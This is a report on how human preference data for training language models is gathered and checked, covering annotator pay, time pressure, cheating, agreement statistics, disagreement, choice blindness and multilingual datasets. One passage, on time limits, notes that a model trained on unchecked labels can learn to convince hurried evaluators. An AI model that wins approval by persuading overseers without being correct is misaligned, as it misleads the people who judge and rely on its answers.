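In 2022, Anthropic paid its Mechanical Turk workers per task and its Upwork workers by the hour. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on platforms like Upwork. But the two groups of regular workers were about the same size, and the Mechanical Turk group supplied 80% to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week. The average Mechanical Turk worker therefore produced four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork worker. Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to the Mechanical Turk workers' willingness to take on more work and partly to a pay structure that encouraged quicker conversations.

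The company aimed to pay all workers well above California's minimum wage, and often gave Mechanical Turk workers bonuses when a technical fault cost them time. Late in the project it let the Upwork workers edit a response as well as choose one. Editing takes longer than clicking, so someone on a fixed fee would earn less per hour by doing it. Bai and colleagues were describing the quality of conversations, though, and didn't show that hourly workers chose the better response more often.

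Older experiments suggest that how people are paid can matter more than how much. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, gave Mechanical Turk workers simple tasks such as word puzzles. Higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. Paying per finished puzzle produced better work at lower cost than paying per word found. The tasks did not involve judging a chatbot's answers, so the results are only weak evidence about preference data.

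An hourly wage with a strict time target can work much like a fee per task. In Dzieza's feature on 凤凰网, a retail expert writing difficult prompts for Mercor saw her target fall from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. Suppose such a task takes five hours and the advertised wage is $45 an hour. If the vendor pays only up to the 3.5-hour target, the worker gets $157.50, or $31.50 per hour worked.

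Some workers hide how long their tasks take. Chris, a television producer, worked under a program called Insightful that tracked his hours to the second. He switched it off while reading instructions, and kept working unpaid when he ran over his target. This probably makes the targets worse for everyone, because the vendor's records show tasks taking less time than they did.

### Advertised pay in late 2026

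AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects hourly rates from vendors' public job boards. The table shows the lowest and highest platform medians for November 7 to December 4, 2026.

| Kind of work | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | $24 (Volga Partners) | $300 (Surge AI) |
| Safety testing, open to US residents | $50 (Mercor) | $150 (AfterQuery) |
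| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake) |
| Law | $20 (RWS) | $141 (IXO) |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |
| English-language work | $12 (OpenTrain AI) | $160 (Alignerr) |

Pay seems to depend at least as much on the platform as on the profession. Some of the spread reflects seniority, since one advertisement for a lawyer may be aimed at new graduates and another at partners. Location also affects pay. When the first row includes jobs in every country, the lowest pay falls to $12 at Welo Data, partly because Welo Data and Surge hire in different places.

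Press reports tend to feature the highest pay rates. PYMNTS repeats Bloomberg's figures of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes platforms recruiting professionals at $100 an hour or more. These offered rates don't show how many hours of work people get.

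### What people report earning

Mercor pays its 30,000 daily contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star, or about $133 each. At Mercor's average rate of $95 an hour, reported in 2025, that covers only 1.4 hours of work. Either most contractors work short days or many earn far less than $95 an hour.

The best evidence on ordinary US data workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google employees and contractors, and the advocacy group TechEquity. It draws on a survey of 160 people and interviews with 15. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. At $15 an hour, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid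 ones would average $11.76 an hour.

The survey covers all data work, not only preference labeling. Both organizations campaign on these workers' behalf, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. But its wage figure isn't far below what journalists have found. The contractor GlobalLogic paid raters of Google's AI products $16 to $21 an hour, according to daily.dev's summary of a Guardian investigation. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* reports that an early group of "super raters", including writers and teachers, got $28 to $32, while later hires through other contractors got $18 to $22.

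Unpaid training lowers the real wage further. The newsletter Breaking Even This Week cites a December 2025 investigation in which workers on Outlier, a Scale AI platform, described 40 hours of unpaid onboarding and a fall in effective pay from about $50 an hour to $20. This account is secondhand. At those rates, a person who trains unpaid for 40 hours and then works 40 hours at $50 an hour averages $25 an hour.

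Some workers are paid well. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors call the pay excellent, and Dzieza met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month.

Pay outside the US is less well documented. The figure that appears most often in the press is TIME's finding, repeated by Fortune (2023), that workers in Kenya had earned $2 an hour for making ChatGPT less toxic. That figure is too old to use as a current rate for Kenya, and it is even less reliable as a guide to pay in other countries. The African workers in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) objected to exploitative conditions rather than to data work itself, and they wanted recognition of their skills.

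### Sudden stops and pay cuts

The screenwriter askhoma's essay *I Work in Hollywood* describes a project that was supposed to provide 20 hours of work a week for two months. The writer worked ten hours a week for two weeks, about an eighth of the promised total, before the project closed without notice.

In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta that employed roughly 5,000 people to tag videos at $21 an hour, then invited them to join another at $16. Workers told Dzieza the job was exactly the same, and a contractor quoted in VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* called the tasks nearly identical. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, called the claims "inaccurate". She told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

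The way laboratories buy data partly explains the pressure on workers' pay and time. Work often stops while a laboratory tests the latest batch. If the laboratory then changes the instructions so that each task takes longer, the vendor's original price is too low. The vendor can absorb the loss, cut pay or demand faster work. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza interviewed said that demands had grown while time and pay shrank.

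Vendors also have little reason to limit recruitment, because contractors cost them nothing while idle, and with a large pool someone always starts quickly when tasks arrive. Katya, the former journalist whose interviewer was an AI, said that when tasks appeared, her colleagues "jumped on them like piranhas" as a bar on the screen counted down how many were left. She had applied for dozens of Mercor jobs and got three.

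Several class actions allege that Mercor controls its workers so closely that they are really employees. At least seven more suits followed a data breach (Bindley, 2026, *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*).

### Time targets and distressing material

Raters complained about time targets before there was a market for specialists. In 2023, people who rated Google's Bard chatbot through the contractor Appen said an automated system flagged them for taking too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews, according to Fortune. Appen didn't respond.

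Two years later, Varsha Bansal of the Guardian interviewed 10 current and former GlobalLogic workers for an investigation that Casilli (2025) reproduces in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. One was Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas. Briefly's summary says she had dozens of tasks a day, with about ten minutes for each. Many involved violent or sexual material, which the job description hadn't mentioned, and she had panic attacks. Her employer gave her no warning or mental health support.

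Google told the Guardian that its suppliers employ the raters, and that the ratings help measure its systems but don't directly affect its models. If so, these workers were evaluating Gemini rather than supplying its preference data, though people who supply that data may work under similar conditions. The Nation (2025) reported that GlobalLogic's raters had tried to organize, and the company declined to comment. Almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic that September, after several had complained about pay and conditions, according to an AFP report reproduced in Casilli's *New Report by AFP*.

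A Kenyan association of data labelers wants a code of conduct with employment contracts, fair pay, breaks and psychological support. OpenAI told AFP that it takes "appropriate action" over breaches of contract. Sama, a vendor with a long history in this work, is winding down, according to a letter to its creditors seen by Perrigo (2026) for *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*.

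Some precautions are easy to take. Anthropic warned its 2022 workers that trying to provoke harmful responses might expose them to upsetting text, and it frequently invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

### Whether rushing and fatigue lower quality

In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, more than half of the US workers whose tasks had an estimated completion time felt that it was often too short for accurate work. These workers know the tasks firsthand, but they also stand to benefit from longer estimates, and the survey didn't measure their accuracy.

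Most of the evidence from preference labels themselves is indirect. Haste may have contributed to the poor crowd labels in *HumanAgencyBench*, and fatigue to the weaker training results reported by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, but neither study tested these explanations.

Survey researchers have tested fatigue more directly. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) varied where blocks of questions appeared in a web survey and found that people answered faster, more briefly and more uniformly when the questions came late. An annotator in the fifth hour of a shift might likewise start choosing whichever response is longer. But annotators also get better with practice, so someone comparing their two-hundredth pair of recipes may be both faster and more accurate than on the first day.

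A direct test of time pressure would give annotators the same pairs, randomly assign them a limit of three minutes, ten minutes or none, and compare their choices with labels from people who had checked every claim. A test of fatigue would need to show the pairs in random order, so that hard ones didn't collect at the end of a shift. None of the studies above ran such an experiment on preference labels. Vendors that track work to the second probably already have much of the data for the fatigue test.

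Until someone runs such experiments, it seems reasonable to expect time limits to do the most harm when evaluators need to check an answer. A model trained on labels given without that checking can learn to convince hurried evaluators.

### Random clicks, shared accounts and false locations

The simplest way to cheat is to choose without reading. Suppose careful annotators would prefer response A 80% of the time, but a fifth of the labels are random clicks. The observed share is then:

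0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74

The best score gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05, so the reward model still scores A higher, but by a smaller margin. The developer can recover some of the lost precision by buying more labels.

Annotators who follow a lazy rule, such as always picking the longer response, do more harm than those who click at random. Suppose careful annotators are evenly split between a long response and a short one, but 30% of the labels come from people who follow this rule. The long response then wins 65% of the time, and a reward model trained on these labels scores it 0.62 higher (in log-odds) when the two should score the same. Buying more labels from the same group reinforces this error.

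The best-known case of bad work on a large scale involves Scale AI. In 2025, the magazine Inc. obtained internal documents about "Bulba Experts", a program that was supposed to use experts to train Google's AI. According to Futurism's account of the documents, contributors flooded the program with gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT models between March 2023 and April 2024, and many still got paid. Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received any data. The documents mostly describe bad writing, which is easier to notice than a careless choice between two responses.

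Cheating can also start before any labeling. A qualified person can pass the screening test and then let someone else use the account. An interview on camera, like Mercor's, only confirms who attended the interview. Large differences in pay between countries give people a reason to disguise their location, for example by routing their connection through the US. A false location matters if the developer wanted to know what Americans prefer, or needed a lawyer who knows American law. It needn't produce wrong labels on a task like judging code, which a person in Nairobi may do just as well as one in Denver.

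### Language models doing the work

Vendors forbid annotators to use AI because they sell verified human judgment. Annotators may be tempted to break this rule, since a language model can compare two responses in seconds at almost no cost.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) tried to measure how many crowd workers use language models to do their tasks. The researchers had Mechanical Turk workers summarize research abstracts, recorded their keystrokes and trained a classifier to recognize text from a language model. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used one. The study was small, and summarizing abstracts is a task that ChatGPT does well.

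In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated LLM use at about 30% on a summarization task when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The summaries written with AI were good but resembled one another. When the researchers asked workers not to use AI, the summaries contained fewer of the essential keywords, so a buyer who judged only quality might have preferred summaries written with AI.

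These percentages don't transfer directly to comparisons. Using a model saves a lot of typing when writing a summary, but it may save little effort when comparing two short replies, though it would save much more with two long reports. Cheating on a comparison is also harder to detect, because a click leaves no text to classify.

Futurism reports that a Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal the company had caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs, and that she cited corner-cutting as the reason for its time-tracking software. But tracking and tight targets may also encourage the cheating they are meant to prevent. When her target fell to three and a half hours, Dzieza's retail expert turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt they couldn't answer. She then had another chatbot check whether the prompt sounded like AI and, if it did, make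 it sound more human.

If annotators let a language model choose for them, the developer unknowingly pays human rates for AI feedback and gets the model's biases with it. Annotators who consult the same model will also tend to agree with each other, so their work may look unusually reliable.

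## Quality control and disagreement

The developer has to decide which labels in each batch to train on. Some come from people who guessed or rushed, and others are careful judgments that differ from everyone else's. The two can look identical in the data, and most quality checks treat disagreement as a sign of bad work.

### From training to filtering

NVIDIA has described the checks behind its HelpSteer datasets in unusual detail. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that NVIDIA and its vendor, Scale AI, discarded about half of the annotations they collected. If each label cost $5, discarding half would raise the cost of each label kept to about $10.

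Quality control starts before the paid work. For the first *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), about 200 annotators worked from guidelines that defined every level of every rating, with examples. They could join only after passing a training course and preliminary assignments. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends a small pilot and practice rounds with a researcher on hand to answer questions. If people in the pilot disagree about a case that the guidelines don't cover, the developer can fix the guidelines before paying for thousands of labels.

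Once the work begins, the developer can mix in gold items, which have a known correct answer, such as a pair in which one response gets a simple sum wrong. If the pass mark is 80%, someone guessing between the two responses has a 5.5% chance of passing a test of 10 gold items and a 0.6% chance of passing a test of 20.

A longer test doesn't always help honest workers, though. An annotator who gets 90% of gold items right fails the ten-item test 7% of the time and the 20-item test 4% of the time. For an annotator who gets 80% right, the rates are 32% and 37%. Gold items therefore need answers that any careful person would get. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that preferences often have no correct answer, which makes such items hard to write. A gold item about tone may only test whether the annotator shares the developer's taste. The better response should be the shorter one about half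 the time, or someone who always picks the longer response could pass.

Gold items add proportionally more work when each annotator labels only a few items. More than 6,400 people labeled *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and Wang and colleagues kept three labels for each of its 40,476 pairs. That is about 19 labels per person, so giving everyone a 20-item test would have roughly doubled the work.

Another way to check annotators is to have several of them label the same item. For *HelpSteer2*, three people scored each response, and two more were added if the helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth needed the extra two. Scale AI then put every annotation through automated checks and at least two human reviews. A review is probably weaker evidence than a fresh label, because a reviewer who sees the original answer may go along with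 it.

Developers can also check how long annotators take to choose and ask them for a reason. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* explained each choice in 10 to 50 words. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort such explanations. The model classified 90.1% as mentioning factors close to the qualities in the guidelines, 5.9% as mentioning style, and 1.4% as mentioning factors linked to sycophancy. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance had kept annotators focused on substance. But annotators learn which reasons a reviewer will accept, and someone who liked a response for its headings may write that it was clearer.

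The last steps remove annotators and items. Scale AI dropped work from annotators it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others. Annotators may disagree because they are careless, have unusual taste or are good at spotting errors that others miss, and this rule drops their work in all three cases. The researchers also filtered the scores much as they later filtered preference ratings, keeping the three closest for each item and dropping pairs on which annotators still disagreed.

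### Kappa and alpha

Raw agreement rates include agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement between two annotators, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. If they agree on 70% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.20/0.50, or 0.4, which means they achieved 40% of the possible improvement over chance. If both annotators call 90% of responses safe, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so even 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

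On scales with several levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily than small ones. With quadratic weights, a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected from shuffling the labels among the items. If the observed disagreement is 30% and the expected disagreement is 50%, alpha is also 0.4. Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if each saw only some of the items, as is usual in preference data. Kraus and Kroll recommend alpha for that case and Cohen's kappa for two annotators.

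Wang and colleagues used a weighted Cohen's kappa to follow the effect of their checks:

| Quality | First labels | After clearer guidelines, reviews and removals | After dropping divided items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

Part of the rise in agreement probably reflects better work, since the researchers had settled questions that the original guidelines left open, such as whether a response's coherence depends on earlier turns of the conversation. But they also started keeping only the three closest labels, which raises agreement by itself. Suppose five people choose between A and B by tossing coins. At least three coins must land the same way, so keeping the three closest labels produces perfect agreement on every pair and a kappa of 1, even though the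 labels contain no information.

High agreement doesn't make labels valid. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programs by how violent they were and concentrated on getting coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

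The table below compares figures for Anthropic's 2022 assistant and InstructGPT with those from two later studies. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had students relabel some of Anthropic's pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, including labels left out of the published HelpSteer2. The kappas marked "about" are calculated assuming 50% agreement by chance.

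| Whose labels | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers against its workers | 63% | about 0.26 |
| InstructGPT's training annotators | 72.6% | about 0.45 |
| InstructGPT's unscreened annotators | 77.3% | about 0.55 |
| Students relabeling Anthropic's pairs | 59% | 0.40 (weighted) |
| MultiPref, before filtering | Not given | 0.27 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer2, before filtering | Not given | 0.39 (weighted) |
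| HelpSteer3-Preference, after filtering | Not given | 0.89 (weighted) |

These figures can't be used to rank the annotators, because Anthropic measured agreement between its workers and its researchers, while OpenAI measured agreement among annotators. The prompts and models also differed, and two people agree more easily when one response is plainly worse. Anthropic's figure comes from only about 320 comparisons, so sampling error alone is about five points either way. Anthropic also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because its reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

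The measured agreement rate also depends on how ties are counted. The students, who could answer "no preference", gave identical answers on 59% of pairs. Agreement rises to 81% if a "no preference" from either student counts as agreement. Their raw agreement is lower than Anthropic's 63%, but their kappa is higher because a third option makes chance agreement less likely and the weighted kappa gives partial credit when only one student answers "no preference".

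The 0.89 agreement score for HelpSteer3-Preference was measured on labels already selected for agreement. The score shows that the published labels are consistent, but a new annotator from the same workforce would probably agree with them less often.

### Causes of disagreement

In one MultiPref prompt, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace is a better gift. One response is 356 words of advice, and the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on the person. If two annotators prefer different responses, there are at least four possible reasons. One of them may have skimmed the long answer and missed something. The guidelines may not cover how much detail a simple question deserves. The user didn't say who the gift was for, so the annotators may have imagined different people. Or one of them may prefer short answers.

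The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. More labels or more careful annotators reduce mistakes, and better guidelines clarify unclear rules. An ambiguous prompt may call for a response that asks a clarifying question. When annotators differ in taste, the developer can record the split or choose a policy, as it does when deciding between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines.

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators favored different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. They read examples from both datasets and listed the apparent causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

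| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes by annotators. The table supports a weaker claim, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't show that length caused the disagreement. When three of the researchers independently classified the same examples, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. Still, errors appear in at most a quarter of the pairs on which annotators disagreed, so carelessness seems unlikely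 to explain most of the rest.

Dsouza and Kovatchev tested whether some pairs are ambiguous. They recruited 33 computer science students to judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with two students judging each item. In one session the students scored each response on its own from 1 to 5, and in another they compared the same responses side by side. The instructions were deliberately vague about what "quality" meant.

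Agreement was similar in both formats, but the students disagreed about different items in each. The researchers called an item ambiguous if its two labels were at least three points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. When the researchers replaced the students with small language models, the models' ambiguous items overlapped with the students' by less than 0.07. The researchers conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format and for every kind of annotator.

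With only two people per item, though, chance strongly affects which items look ambiguous. If opinion on a pair is evenly split, two annotators will agree half the time, so the pair may look divisive in one session and clear in the next. The study also found that a student's scores and comparisons favored the same response only 60% of the time. Either the change in format or ordinary inconsistency could explain this. Having students repeat the same format would have separated the two explanations, but the study did not include that step.

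### What majority votes and filters remove

A majority vote works well against independent mistakes. If each annotator has an 80% chance of choosing the correct response, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%.

Majority voting exaggerates differences in taste. Suppose 60% of people prefer responses with headings. Individual labels favor headings 60% of the time, which gives a score gap of 0.41. The majority label from five people favors them 68% of the time, which raises the gap to 0.77. With larger groups, the minority preference nearly disappears from the labels, although 40% of users still prefer responses without headings.

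Zhang and colleagues found that keeping every label mostly doesn't teach a reward model which pairs divide people. Even when trained on every label, their models gave about the same score gaps to divided pairs as to pairs on which people agreed. The Bradley-Terry loss favors a small gap for divided pairs, but to produce one, the model has to recognize from the text alone that people will disagree, and its single score per response doesn't represent disagreement directly.

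The researchers then trained models that predict both an average score and a spread for each response. They measured how often a model rated a random pair that annotators disagreed on as more divisive than a random pair they agreed on. Guessing would score 50%. Ordinary reward models scored 40% to 49%, while the new ones scored 58% to 62% and predicted annotators' choices no less accurately. The gain is modest, and training such a model requires several labels per pair.

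Filtering goes further than voting because it removes the whole pair. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the pairs with the largest disagreements, about 13% of the comparisons, weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72. The remaining data, which they describe as high quality, is more consistent, but a model can't learn from it how to handle requests its users disagree about.

### Swapped choices

Quality checks rely on annotators knowing what they chose and why. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) tested this assumption. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each judged 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, a new page showed them one response, labeled as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had selected it. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

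Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 times (9%) that the page swapped the answer they had chosen for the one they had rejected, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. Psychologists call this failure to notice choice blindness, and had earlier found it with photographs of faces. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page then showed the rejected answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

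The explanations suggest that the participants remembered more than the 9% implies:

| What the explanation described | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The response on the page | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either | 35.5% |

In a third of cases, people defended their original choice without noticing that the page showed the response they had rejected. Only a fifth of the explanations clearly adopted the rejected response. Language models sorted most of the explanations into these categories. Unlike many annotation tools, the page never showed both responses together.

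The experiment is good evidence against relying on written reasons as a check. The participants had approval ratings of at least 95%, the software screened their explanations for length and variety, and explanations after unnoticed swaps were no shorter or quicker than explanations of real choices. But it doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. To find that out, Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again and ask them to choose.

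Wu also tested how mislabeling affects a reward model by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in part of Anthropic's training data. A small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. It halved at about 16% wrong labels for the small model and about 33% for a larger one.

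Like random clicks, reversed labels shrink the best gap between the two responses' scores but usually don't change which response wins, so it is reasonable for the gap to narrow when labels are reversed. A developer who monitors only accuracy could miss many bad labels. Mistakes on close calls may matter more than random ones, since reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps did much more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest.

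These tests don't measure the harm from choice blindness, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the responses and the dataset keeps the annotator's original choice. Reversing labels shows the effect of a given error rate, but not how often annotators make such errors.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated from 1 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person had given identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One participant scored the same greeting and polite reply at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a correct answer about burying a geocache at 89 and then at 15. The researchers judged that in 57% of these cases the person probably had no real preference to report. They examined only inconsistent cases, so that percentage doesn't measure how common ratings without a real preference are overall.

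For PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and 16.7% of people's scores for these pairs differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

PluriHarms also reports that removing the least consistent annotators changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm. The more consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the combined labels more permissive, rather than adding random noise that averages out.

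For this analysis, the researchers measured consistency across related prompts rather than repeated items. They looked at how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, and compared this with a baseline for that person. Someone who rates nearly every privacy prompt close to 100 has little room to vary and may look consistent. Someone who finds half of them harmless and half alarming may look inconsistent, though they could be drawing a careful distinction. The baseline may not fully correct for these effects. So the 18.6% shows that the verdicts depend heavily on who remains in the group, but not that the people removed were wrong. The researchers say it is unknown whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

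People judge clear differences in quality much more reliably, and many comparisons involve one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this, and their data supports it. Only 5% of people gave two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives scores more than 30 points apart, compared with 24% for the reactor requests. The study also collected ratings rather than comparisons, and a person who scores the same greeting 10 one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude reply every time. These points are less reassuring for comparisons between two responses from strong modern models, which are often both good, and for questions about values.

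A small number of hidden repeats would show how much of the disagreement in a dataset comes from inconsistency. Suppose annotators see some pairs again a week later and give the same label 90% of the time, while two different annotators agree 70% of the time. If slips are random, two people with identical views would also agree 90% of the time, so the 70% rate implies that annotators' views differ on about a quarter of the pairs (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70). To learn whether they have different tastes or just understand "helpful" differently, the developer has to ask them, because someone who always takes it to mean "kind" will label repeats consistently. Repeating 2,000 pairs in a set of 100,000 would cost $10,000 at $5 each, or 2% of the budget, but the most widely used preference datasets don't include any repeats.

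## Other languages, other countries and volunteers

A developer that wants its assistant to work well in Hindi needs Hindi prompts and people who can judge the answers. If it translates English prompts, annotators in every country see the same requests, so the developer can compare their choices, but the requests come from the lives of English speakers. For example, a question about how much to tip a waiter makes little sense in Tokyo, where people rarely tip. The developer can instead collect prompts from local people. These suit the country, but they make comparison harder. If Italians ask about pensions and Indians ask about entrance exams, a difference in the answers they prefer may come from the subject rather than the people.

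In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people from many countries write their own prompts, but only in English. Wang and colleagues built the multilingual part of HelpSteer3 from prompts that ChatGPT users had already written in their own languages. The Community Alignment dataset, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced, has both translated prompts and prompts that annotators wrote themselves.

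| Dataset | Annotators | Languages | Source of prompts | Shared prompts across countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | English | The annotators | Only by coincidence |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | Fluent speakers from the vendor Translated | 13, none of them English | ChatGPT users | No |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | A language model, with translation, and the annotators | Yes, for the translated prompts |

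The multilingual part of HelpSteer3 has 8,063 response pairs. Chinese accounts for 30% of them, and Indonesian, the least common language, for 2%, or about 170 pairs. There is no Arabic or Hindi. Using real prompts avoids translation, but makes the mix of languages depend on who was sharing ChatGPT conversations in early 2023. Wang and colleagues told annotators to penalize responses in the wrong language, a rule that English-only guidelines rarely need.

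Community Alignment has 233,319 judgments, 66% of them in languages other than English. For each judgment, an annotator chose the response they personally preferred out of four, which gives three pairwise comparisons per judgment and about 700,000 in total. The median annotator made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to study one person's taste. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

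The annotators came through a data labeling platform, so the full group doesn't represent the five countries. The researchers also prepared a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. This balancing can't correct for every difference between annotators and the general population, such as comfort with computers.

### What PRISM found about differences between people

Kirk and colleagues recruited their participants on Prolific in late 2023. Two groups roughly matched the US and UK populations on age, gender and ethnicity. For other countries, the researchers ran 33 separate studies with quotas so that the platform's many European and North American workers wouldn't dominate. Even so, the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

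Participants first answered a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then held six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people in their community would disagree on. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider. The work took about 70 minutes and paid £9 an hour.

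Most people in the survey agreed that qualities such as factual accuracy and fluency were important, and these qualities received average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. People were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, which averaged 54, with answers spread widely on both sides.

A person's background also predicted some of what they asked about. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. The researchers tested links between background and topic, allowing for the type of conversation, and found that 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance.

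The ranking of the 21 models depended on who was asked. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, while Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of this variation is probably chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. Some may come from differences in topic, since participants wrote their own prompts. A few prompts from different people were nearly identical, including "Does God exist?" from seven religious and seven nonreligious participants, and people still differed in which answers they liked.

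No model came close to pleasing everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model won 45% of the time when shown with three others, compared with 25% for a model chosen at random. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting small groups choose one model for everybody. Smaller groups more often chose a model that the population liked less. The model chosen by a group of 100 white Americans had a slightly better average across the population than the one chosen by a representative group of 100 Americans, but it left nonwhite participants worse off.

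### Whether preferences carry over between languages

If people's judgments in English also improve a model's answers in Turkish, a developer needs fewer Turkish annotators. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* with Aya 23 8B, a Cohere model that covers 23 languages. They trained one version on preferences for 50,000 English prompts and another on the same number of prompts split equally among English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each version's answers with the original model's.

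In languages outside the training data, the English version won 46.3% of the time and the five-language version 54.9%. Ties count as neither wins nor losses, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement. The researchers concluded that English data alone helped other languages. Both versions had the same number of prompts, so the extra gain came from the mix of languages, not from more data.

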